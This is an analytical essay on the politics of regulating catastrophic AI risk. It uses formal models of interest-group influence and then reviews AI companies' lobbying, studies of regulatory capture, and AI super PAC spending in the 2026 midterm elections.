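A rule against catastrophic AI risk falls under entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would pay for it and everyone would be safer. Such a law usually needs an entrepreneur, which here means a politician, journalist or campaigner who takes up the cause of people who have not organized, often by using a scandal or disaster to embarrass the industry. Wilson's scheme therefore allows for laws that Stigler's theory would rule out, but those laws depend on an entrepreneur to promote them.

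Blocking an AI safety rule, or preempting state rules without replacing them, resembles client politics because a few developers save money while everyone else bears a little more risk. Client politics is most likely to succeed when few people are paying attention, since the people who lose have no organization to warn them. Preemption fits the pattern less well because it would also take power from state officials, who are well organized.

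The politics of a rule can also change after it passes. The policy entrepreneur moves on to another cause and the newspapers lose interest, but the developers still deal with the agency every week. A law that began in a burst of public anger may then be enforced by officials who hear almost only from the companies.

Perceived costs matter as much in this scheme as actual costs. If developers convince their users that a rule will take away a product they like, the costs will look diffuse and the politics will become more majoritarian. The scheme also cannot be used to predict how weak a rule will be, which requires a theory that assigns a weight to each side.

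### A model of pressure on a safety rule

In *Protection for Sale* (1994), the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman describe trade policy as a kind of auction. Each organized interest group tells the policymaker how much it would contribute for each possible set of tariffs. The policymaker cares about both contributions and general welfare, and picks the policy with the best combination of the two. *Common Agency and Coordination*, by Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, extends the approach to government policy in general.

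Each group's offer, at least near the final outcome, rises and falls with the policy's value to its members. The policymaker therefore counts an organized person's gains and losses twice, once as part of general welfare and again through the contributions. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical test also called *Protection for Sale*, derive the same policy from ordinary bargaining, in which the policymaker and the lobbies choose the policy with the greatest combined benefit to them.

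The following version replaces tariffs with a safety rule. It is an illustration, and the values in it are invented.

Let s be the strictness of the rule. The public gets a benefit of bs, so each step in strictness is worth the same amount, b. The firms pay cs²/2, so each step costs more than the last, on the assumption that they adopt the cheapest safeguards first. The total gain to society is

bs − cs²/2.

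Making regulation slightly stricter adds benefits at a rate of b and costs at a rate of cs. The best level of strictness, s* = b/c, is where the two rates are equal.

The government puts a weight a on general welfare and a weight of 1 on contributions. Some organization represents a share α of the public, and this organized public gains αbs from the rule. Firms that bear a share φ of the cost lobby against it, and they lose φcs²/2. The outcome is the strictness that maximizes

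a(bs − cs²/2) + αbs − φcs²/2,

which is the same as

(a + α)bs − (a + φ)cs²/2.

Another step now adds (a + α)b and subtracts (a + φ)cs. Setting the two equal and dividing by s* gives

s/s* = (a + α) / (a + φ).

The rule will be half as strict as it should be if a is 1, all the firms lobby and nobody represents the public. The table shows the effect of changing each value alone, and then all three together. Its last column compares the total gain to society with the most that any rule could achieve.

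| Case | a | α | φ | s/s* | Share of the best total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| More weight on welfare | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 96% |
| Some of the public organized | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Half the industry lobbying | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 89% |
| All three changes | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 99.6% |

A rule half as strict still achieves three-quarters of the gain, because the first safeguards cost the least and protect as much as the later ones. This may not hold for catastrophic risk. If an AI system can escape through any one of several gaps, closing half of them may achieve very little, and the weaker rule would be much worse than the table suggests.

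Suppose b is $10 billion and c is $1 billion. The best strictness is then 10, at which the public gains $100 billion and the firms pay $50 billion. At the starting point, lobbying reduces the strictness to 5, so the public gains $50 billion and the firms pay $12.5 billion. Lobbying therefore saves the firms $37.5 billion and costs the public $50 billion, leaving society $12.5 billion worse off. If a is 1, the firms must give the government $12.5 billion to make up for this net loss, which leaves them $25 billion ahead.

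No industry gives politicians $12.5 billion, so the payments in the model have to stand for everything of political value that an industry can offer, including expertise, favorable publicity and jobs in a politician's district. Even then, the model is a better guide to the direction of policy than to the size of contributions, about which Goldberg and Maggi note that it gives no simple prediction.

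### Public attention, advocacy and industry division

*Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (Grossman and Helpman 1994, final version 1996) explains how the weight a might come from competition for votes rather than from a politician's fixed character. In the model, two parties compete for votes. Informed voters know where each party stands on an issue and vote accordingly, while uninformed voters respond to campaign advertising. A party that adopts an industry's preferred policy loses some informed voters but can use the industry's money to win uninformed ones.

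Let u be the share of voters who are uninformed. In their model the weight on welfare is proportional to

(1 − u)f / (uh),

where h measures how many uninformed votes a dollar of advertising wins. The term f is larger when more of the informed voters are nearly indifferent between the parties and would switch over a policy. If u falls from 80 percent to 50 percent, (1 − u)/u rises from 0.25 to 1, and a becomes four times as large. That is the change from 1 to 4 in the table, so it is reasonable to read a as a measure of public attention.

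However, a voter who pays attention to AI and fears it, but doesn't know which candidate supports which bill, is still uninformed in this model, and a developer's advertisement might win their vote.

The formula also shows how party loyalty can weaken the public's influence. When most voters would never leave their party over AI, f is small and a party loses few votes by taking an unpopular position on AI. Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, add that the party whose fixed positions are more popular is more likely to cater to special interests, because lobbies care more about influencing the party that will probably govern. In the model with one lobby, a party with an 80 percent chance of enacting its program gives the lobby's interests four times as much weight as a party with a 20 percent chance does.

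They also apply the model to an industry whose production harms others. The average voter would do best under a Pigouvian tax, but if the industry ties its contributions to the tax rate, both parties will propose a lower tax and may even propose a subsidy.

The organized share α represents advocacy. Taken literally, an α of 0.2 means that a fifth of American households have formed a lobby that will pay up to what the rule is worth to them. In practice, altruistic donors would have to pay on their behalf. The model assumes that every lobby can afford to pay what a policy is worth to it, but few advocacy groups could. A group that speaks for 60 million people on a small budget will have less effect than an α based on its number of supporters would imply.

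The last quantity, φ, is the share of the industry's cost that the lobbying reflects. It falls when some firms stay out because they can comply cheaply or expect the rule to hurt their rivals more. It also falls when firms free ride on one another. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $10 billion, including $4 billion for one large firm. If that firm lobbies alone and considers only its own costs, φ is 0.4, and the rule is 71 percent as strict as the best rule, even though every firm opposes it.

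If α is larger than φ, the rule will be too strict. With a equal to 1, an α of 0.5 and a φ of 0.2 produce a rule 25 percent stricter than the best one. α could exceed φ if the cost of the rule fell mainly on people who cannot organize, such as the users of a delayed product or the founders of companies that do not exist yet. When α equals φ, the two lobbies cancel out and the rule in the model is exactly right, even if both are very powerful.

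The importance of each quantity also depends on the others. If a is zero, the formula becomes α/φ, so a public with no organization gets no rule. If a is 20, that public gets a rule 95 percent as strict as the best one, even against a united industry. Advocacy and industry division therefore matter most when voters are not following the issue.

### What the model omits

In the model, a single policymaker can set strictness at any level. A real bill has to pass many veto points, so a legislature may produce no rule at all where the formula gives a strictness of 0.80. The same veto points would protect a strict rule once it became law.

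The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the danger is. Suppose the public and the government believe that the rule's benefit is k times its true value. The formula becomes

s/s* = k(a + α) / (a + φ).

If people think the danger is half as large as it really is, the rule at the starting point falls from 0.50 of the best strictness to 0.25. If they think it is twice as large, the error happens to offset the lobbying exactly, and the rule reaches the best strictness. Both errors are plausible. Carvão and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that distorted perceptions of risk lead regulators to overreact to some dangers and neglect others. An industry that knows more about its products than anyone else may also lower k through what it chooses to publish, and records of campaign contributions would not show this influence.

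Strictness is a single number in the model, but nobody is sure which AI safety rules work. A requirement could cost developers a great deal and protect nobody, in which case b is zero and so is the best strictness. Lobbying might also change the kind of rule rather than its severity, for instance by replacing a limit on dangerous models with paperwork that only large companies can afford. Measuring strictness by what firms spend would make that paperwork count as a strict rule.

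Waiting for better evidence can make AI harder to regulate. The Collingridge dilemma, which Carvão and colleagues apply to AI, is that governments can most easily control a technology before they understand its effects, and by the time they understand them, changing the technology has become expensive. The developers who benefit from delay will by then have more revenue and more users, so φ, α and a may all differ from their values when the rule would have been easiest to adopt.

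### How much do governments care about general welfare?

In the table's starting case, a is 1, so the government would accept a dollar of harm to the public in return for a dollar of contributions. Goldberg and Maggi's study suggests that this value of a is far too low, at least for American trade policy.

The study used 1983 data on 107 US manufacturing industries, measuring the share of each industry's imports subject to barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas and antidumping duties. All the industries had made political contributions, so only those that had given more than a certain amount were counted as organized. The results broadly matched the trade model's predictions. Among unorganized industries, those facing more imports relative to their own output had more protection. The model predicts that such industries have less protection if they are organized, but the evidence for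 that was weak.

The government's estimated weight on welfare was surprisingly high, about 0.98, against 0.02 for contributions. Dividing the first by the second gives an *a* of roughly 50 to 70, depending on how the measure of trade barriers is converted into equivalent tariffs. An earlier version, *Protection for Sale* (Goldberg and Maggi 1997), put the range at 50 to 88. Goldberg and Maggi could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare, so lobbying had an effect, but a small one.

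If a is 60, the industry is united and the public is unorganized, the safety rule in the model would reach 60/61, or 98 percent, of the optimal strictness. The rule would be only half as strict as it should be if a were about a sixtieth of Goldberg and Maggi's estimate. If their estimate applied to AI, contributions alone could barely weaken a safety rule, and the prediction that the developers will prevail would need another explanation.

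There are good reasons to doubt that it applies so neatly. Goldberg and Maggi didn't observe how much politicians cared about welfare, but inferred it from low American trade barriers, which covered an average of 13 percent of an industry's imports. Anything else that kept barriers low, such as fear of retaliation by other countries, would look like concern for welfare in their results. Their measure could also miss a good deal of protection. It put coverage in the car industry at 7 percent, although Goldberg had estimated elsewhere that limits on Japanese cars were equivalent to a tariff of about 60 percent. But when they tripled the measure for every industry to allow for this, a, the estimated weight politicians put on welfare, fell only to about 50.

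They also estimated that lobbies represented between 84 and 88 percent of the population, though with a very wide margin of error. That seems too high, which matters because lobbies that represent nearly everyone largely cancel one another out. Later estimates with a smaller share of the population represented still implied that government gives welfare a large weight.

Other economists have questioned the test itself. Ederington and Minier (2008) point out that industries the trade model treats as unorganized do lobby and do receive protection, which is hard to reconcile with the model. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, found that a simpler process with no auction, in which organized industries get protection when imports surge, could generate much the same estimates. Data that fit both accounts cannot show that the auction account is right,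 and the estimate of *a* has a clear meaning only if it is.

Trade policy also differs from AI safety in who opposes the industry. A steel tariff raises costs for carmakers, which are large, organized and quick to object. The trade model leaves out such buyers, so when they defeat a tariff, the result looks like government concern for welfare. Frontier developers also have business customers, but those customers want the next AI model sooner, and no industry suffers monthly losses from a slightly higher risk of catastrophe.

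The trade estimate is therefore probably too high for AI, perhaps by a lot, but it would have to be about fifteen times too high before a united industry could weaken a rule to 80 percent of the ideal strictness. A rule much weaker than that would probably have causes besides contributions, such as voters who don't know what the parties propose, officials who underestimate the risk, and the many stages at which a bill can fail.

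## How AI firms influence lawmakers and regulators

If campaign contributions can weaken a safety rule only slightly, then AI companies either have little influence or get most of it in other ways. Companies cannot legally give their own money to candidates for Congress. Outside elections, they mostly offer officials things other than cash, such as help with their work, technical knowledge and the prospect of a job.

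### What companies offer officials

Companies pay lobbyists for their time and contacts. Lobbyists follow bills, arrange meetings and explain to congressional staff how a clause would affect their client. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that they spend most of this effort on legislators who already agree with them, doing research for offices that are short of staff. Lobbying therefore helps a company's allies do more, but doesn't necessarily win it new ones. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic's spending on lobbyists grew rapidly while the company was at odds with the White House, so the spending evidently did not end the conflict.

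Companies also lobby through trade associations, which can oppose a rule without any member doing so under its own name. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed policy experts who said that these associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Officials tend to treat an association's position as the industry's consensus, and one expert called such a consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, though it depends on members keeping their disagreements private.

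Officials need to know how AI models work, and developers know the most about them. A company that explains its models gets officials' attention and some control over how they understand the problem. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where a legislator's office cannot keep up with them. Companies can also publicize responsible uses of AI and withhold less flattering facts. OpenAI, for example, disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Selective disclosure works badly once officials have another source, such as a government testing institute or a rival company. Officials who catch a company misleading them may also not listen to it the next time.

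A lobbyist may also bring draft legislative text. This saves staff work and lets the company write the definitions that determine how a rule applies. For example, if a bill covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, raising that threshold could exempt several developers without changing the bill's safety requirements. One European expert described industry attempts to raise such a threshold in the European Union's AI Act and to widen its exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. But later amendments can change or remove a company's wording, and other lobbyists bring their own drafts.

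When a company hires a congressional aide, it gets someone who knows how the office works and can reach former colleagues there. Officials who hope for such a job may also go easier on the company, though this is much harder to prove. Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticizing the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that some American companies hired people with close ties to the Trump administration in 2025. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for connections as well as expertise.

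University researchers who study large models often need more computing power than a university can afford. Companies can supply it, along with grants and professorships, and in return they get some influence over which questions researchers study. They can support researchers who already agree with them, which makes those views more prominent without requiring anyone to change their mind or be dishonest. Companies cannot count on the results, however, since the researchers they support may reach conclusions that are unfavorable to them.

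Some of AI companies' arguments appeal even to officials who don't care about company profits. For example, companies regularly tell American policymakers that regulating general-purpose AI would help China win an arms race. Anyone who accepts this will see any safety rule as helping China. But fear of China may also lead a government to want more control over the industry. The US government has used the same fear to justify limits on chip exports, which reduced Nvidia's sales.

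Threats to relocate can influence officials because they fear losing jobs and tax revenue, and they may respond to that fear before any company makes a threat. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. The threat was not very credible, because the Act covers companies that sell AI models in Europe wherever their offices are. OpenAI could have avoided the law only by giving up its European customers.

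### What the lobbying disclosures cover

Companies that lobby the federal government must report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they discussed. The table gives totals in millions of dollars for the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic and for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The 2025 figures for Nvidia and OpenAI come from the watchdog group Issue One, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which gives the limit shown for the company. The quarterly figures come from Tech Oversight, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026),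 in that order.

| Company | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | under 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | almost 5 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | almost 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The last column adds up to $5.8 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the three companies' total for the same quarter at $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference between the two totals to accounting, since Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. The tax definition also covers lobbying of state governments, so Nvidia's figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

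Older technology companies spend far more. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025 and another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent $16.6 million in 2025 and Microsoft spent $10.1 million, according to Raw Story. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's quarterly lobbying spending first passed $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TipRanks. By the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were paying a combined 324 lobbyists by Issue One's count, or about three for every five members of Congress.

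Safety groups have far fewer lobbying resources than industry. The advocacy group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. The other 15 percent worked for all other interests, so groups concerned with catastrophic risk can have employed only a fraction of them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all of the money is on the side of no regulation. Some companies do favor more oversight, but he is right about the imbalance in resources.

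None of these totals measures spending against safety rules, because a company reports one sum for all its federal lobbying and lists the subjects without dividing the money among them. In the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and who should pay for the electricity that data centers use. OpenAI's subjects included copyright as well as safety oversight, and Nvidia's included 6G networks and quantum computing. Meta's total is even harder to interpret, since Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy among the interests of the largest companies. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a listed subject doesn't show which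 side the company took, so two companies could list the same bill after lobbying against each other.

Broader totals have the same problem. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, but that total could include lobbying by a hospital chain that wants Medicare to pay for diagnostic software.

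### Three studies of capture

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before the companies' spending reached its present level and when hardly any rules for general-purpose AI were in force. They spoke mostly with Americans in government, universities and nonprofits, and with no current employees of companies that develop the models. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. Only four named donations and gifts as an important channel at the time.

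Most were worried about weak or absent rules rather than strict rules that would keep out new competitors. One thought that developers had no reason yet to seek protection from competition because they had not commercialized their products successfully, but they since have. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a more durable reason to doubt that they will seek it, which is that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It also warns that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would all have reason to press an AI regulator to protect them.

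Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The study is a useful early map of the channels of influence, but its counts only record opinions. An expert's mention of agenda-setting does not show that it had any effect, and experts who are given a list of suspected channels will probably mention those channels more often.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, catalogued 27 mechanisms of capture and 249 instances from news coverage. News reports are closer to events than interviews are, and these cover a later and busier period. But journalists write about influence that looks improper or dramatic, and may never report a routine meeting at which a lobbyist gets a definition changed. Failed attempts are probably missing for the same reason, so the catalogue cannot be used to estimate how often a mechanism works. Many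 reported attempts at influence may also fall short of capture, because they need not lead to a harmful policy.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines public comments to federal agencies, a channel of influence that leaves a complete written record. Before a federal agency issues a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the comments it receives from the public. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. Some scholars fear that companies use this process for information capture, gaining control of a decision by supplying more technical material than officials or other groups can match.

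Researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They dropped mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with evidence. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

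Companies also did not stand out for citing themselves. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and they included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

This is good evidence against one specific fear, but citations are an imperfect measure of technical information. A developer may cite nothing when it describes its own unpublished test results, even though nobody else could have supplied them. The business category also covers every company that commented, most of which do not train frontier models. The study also cannot show whether any comment affected a decision, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

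Research on subjects other than AI is mixed on whether business comments have disproportionate influence on federal rules. Studies from around 2000 found little sign that they did, while later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others found that they did. Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged for about two-thirds of the comments they cited. Agencies often cited well-resourced commenters while rejecting their requests, perhaps to prepare for a lawsuit.

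### Does influence follow money?

Nvidia spent about $2.1 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, when its market value was around $6 trillion. If such small sums could buy policy, we would expect the company to spend far more. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about American politics in general in 1972.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviews about 40 studies of whether campaign contributions change legislators' votes. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against the donors' wishes. Legislators' own beliefs, their parties and their voters explained far more. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending nearly $2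 trillion a year. Most campaign money came from individuals, usually in small amounts, and the paper argues that people give for much the same reasons that they give to charity.

This fits the high weight on public welfare that Goldberg and Maggi found in trade policy. But the work predates super PACs, and it concerns recorded votes, which come at the end of the process. A company can win earlier by persuading a committee chair not to schedule a bill. Politicians may also respond to money that is never spent. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), by Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, shows how an interest group can influence a candidate by threatening to fund the opponent. If the candidate gives in, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so it never appears in any record.

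For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists spent four years following a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. The two sides' resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that both sides often had money, since a large company that wants a change usually threatens another large company. Another is that nothing changed on about 60 percent of the issues, however much the supporters of change had spent.

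The first reason applies to AI safety only in part, because no large industry loses money when a safety rule fails. The advantage of the status quo applies fully. For most of the time that companies have lobbied on AI, federal law has contained few binding rules on catastrophic risk, so opponents of new rules could expect to win most of the time even if they spent nothing. When a safety bill fails after heavy lobbying, the lobbying may have had little to do with it. Preemption needs an act of Congress, so an attempt at it is a better test of the industry's strength than a blocked bill.

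Resources may still matter. Existing law already reflects earlier contests, which the wealthier side may have won. The sample also included only issues that had attracted lobbyists, so it left out problems that nobody had managed to raise.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gathered 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether each policy took effect within about four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people at the middle of the income distribution, the views of people at the 90th percentile, and the balance of support among 43 powerful interest groups. When one statistical model included all three, the views of the affluent and of the interest groups each predicted the outcome, while those of the average citizen had almost no independent effect. Policies that 80 percent of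 the public supported took effect only 43 percent of the time.

Critics have focused on comparing the middle with the affluent, who mostly want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a gap too small to suggest oligarchy. The political scientist Peter Enns made the related point that even if politicians listen only to the affluent, ordinary citizens will often get what they want when the affluent want it too.

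These criticisms weaken the more relevant finding, about interest groups, much less. Those groups' positions barely correlated with what the average citizen wanted, so agreement with citizens cannot explain the groups' apparent influence. Still, the whole model accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. It also does not establish that the groups caused those outcomes, since they may choose to back proposals that already look likely to succeed.

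### Access, agendas and changed outcomes

A company has access if officials will meet with it and listen. It sets the agenda if it influences which problems and remedies officials consider, and it changes an outcome if the law or its enforcement would have been different without the company's efforts. Access may lead to influence over the agenda or the outcome, but officials can also listen to a company and then ignore it.

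AI companies have access to senior policymakers in Brussels and Washington. Wei and colleagues report that in 2023, industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. They also report that Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, that year and was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies in every sector want friends in Washington who will listen to them.

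The evidence that the companies set the agenda is weaker. Several experts in the interviews thought that voluntary company policies were becoming the template for regulation, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities. The agreement that six companies made with the White House in September 2026 fits that description, since the companies are to regulate themselves, relying on internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. But a president who dislikes regulation might have preferred such an agreement without any prompting. The companies have also failed to keep the dangers of AI off the agenda. By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills, and POGO cites a count that classes about half of them as attempts to reduce harm.

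Changed outcomes are the hardest form of influence to establish. The EU's AI Act provides some of the better evidence, because successive drafts are public. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and that the draft approved by the European Parliament left out wording that would have done so. But the same draft added duties for the developers of such models. France and Germany later pressed for self-regulation instead, and Mistral lobbied on the same side. The final law kept binding duties for general-purpose models but relaxed some of them for open-source ones. The companies seem to have obtained exceptions and lighter treatment but could not prevent regulation.

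Nvidia appeared to have a clearer success with chip exports. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the company from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision in July, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold that year. But American officials linked the reversal to trade talks in which they wanted Chinese rare-earth minerals, so the administration might have allowed the sales anyway. Huang's meeting may also have helped Nvidia more than all the lobbying it disclosed, even though such a meeting adds almost nothing to reported lobbying spending.

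## How AI money was used in the 2026 elections

Lobbying totals leave out election spending, and the AI industry did little of it before 2025. In the November 2026 midterms, two networks of AI super PACs were among the country's biggest-spending single-issue groups. One wanted light regulation and the other wanted stricter rules, and both had backers in the AI industry.

### A strategy from the crypto industry

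Leading the Future, the network that favors light regulation, copied the methods of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built a huge fund, punished candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and funded friendly ones in both parties. In 2024 it campaigned against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost his seat. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that year that opposing crypto was "a good way to end your career".

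The strategy is a form of deterrence. As in Chamon and Kaplan's theory, a super PAC whose threat works can keep its money and make the same threat again. Suppose it has $50 million, and a serious campaign against one candidate costs $8 million. It can afford to attack only six of the 535 members of Congress, but a legislator considering leading the fight for a strict AI bill knows she would be one of the six. But if 60 members sponsored the bill together, each would face only a one in ten chance of an attack.

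Deterrence also depends on other politicians knowing about the fund, seeing its target lose, and concluding that the advertisements were the reason. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White says that one junior member of Congress would probably have little effect on AI law, and that a major aim of the super PACs is to send a message to other candidates.

Voters often learn nothing about AI from the advertisements. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that Leading the Future's Republican arm ran for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. It called him a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was his support for investing in technology to defeat China. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* gives similar examples from elsewhere, including an advertisement that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies.

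A super PAC that wants a candidate to win will use whatever argument appeals to voters in the district, and arguments about AI seldom did. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so praising a candidate for opposing AI rules would probably have lost votes. The message about AI is aimed at politicians, who can find out from federal filings which super PAC paid for an advertisement.

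One group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, did campaign openly on AI. It ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing Democrats would regulate it for their own benefit. The group supported Republican senator Roger Marshall, who lost.

### Who paid

*AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. Most of its money came from a few people. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Citation Needed,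 White's project tracking such groups, notes that the network shares a strategist with Fairshake.

Some of the money is hard to trace. The network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation for The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

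Public First, the network that favors stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC spends on Democratic races and its Defending Our Values PAC on Republican ones. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, does not disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent vast sums (WYSU, 2026).

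Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, so it is difficult to say who paid for Public First's campaigns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million himself. In an article on Rep. Lieu's office website, Carson says that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have also donated. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists another $30 million that Public First Action received from undisclosed sources.

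Anthropic's condition also matters less than it may seem. A nonprofit that receives $20 million for public education can spend its other donations on elections instead. The education money also increases what the group can legally spend on campaigns, because electoral politics cannot legally be its primary activity.

Meta set up its own committees for state elections. The anonymous tracker recorded $1.9 million of spending, with committees active in Texas and Illinois. Two other committees held a total of $65 million but had not begun to spend it. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, began campaigning in June 2026 against candidates the AI industry supported.

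### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI developers. In 2026 he ran for Congress in Manhattan, where winning the Democratic primary in June nearly guarantees winning the seat. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him.

Bores had even more AI money behind him, though estimates differ. Sataua estimates that Public First spent about $15 million on him. Rogelberg's $19 million figure covers all the super PACs that supported him on AI safety. Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would leave about $13 million for Public First.

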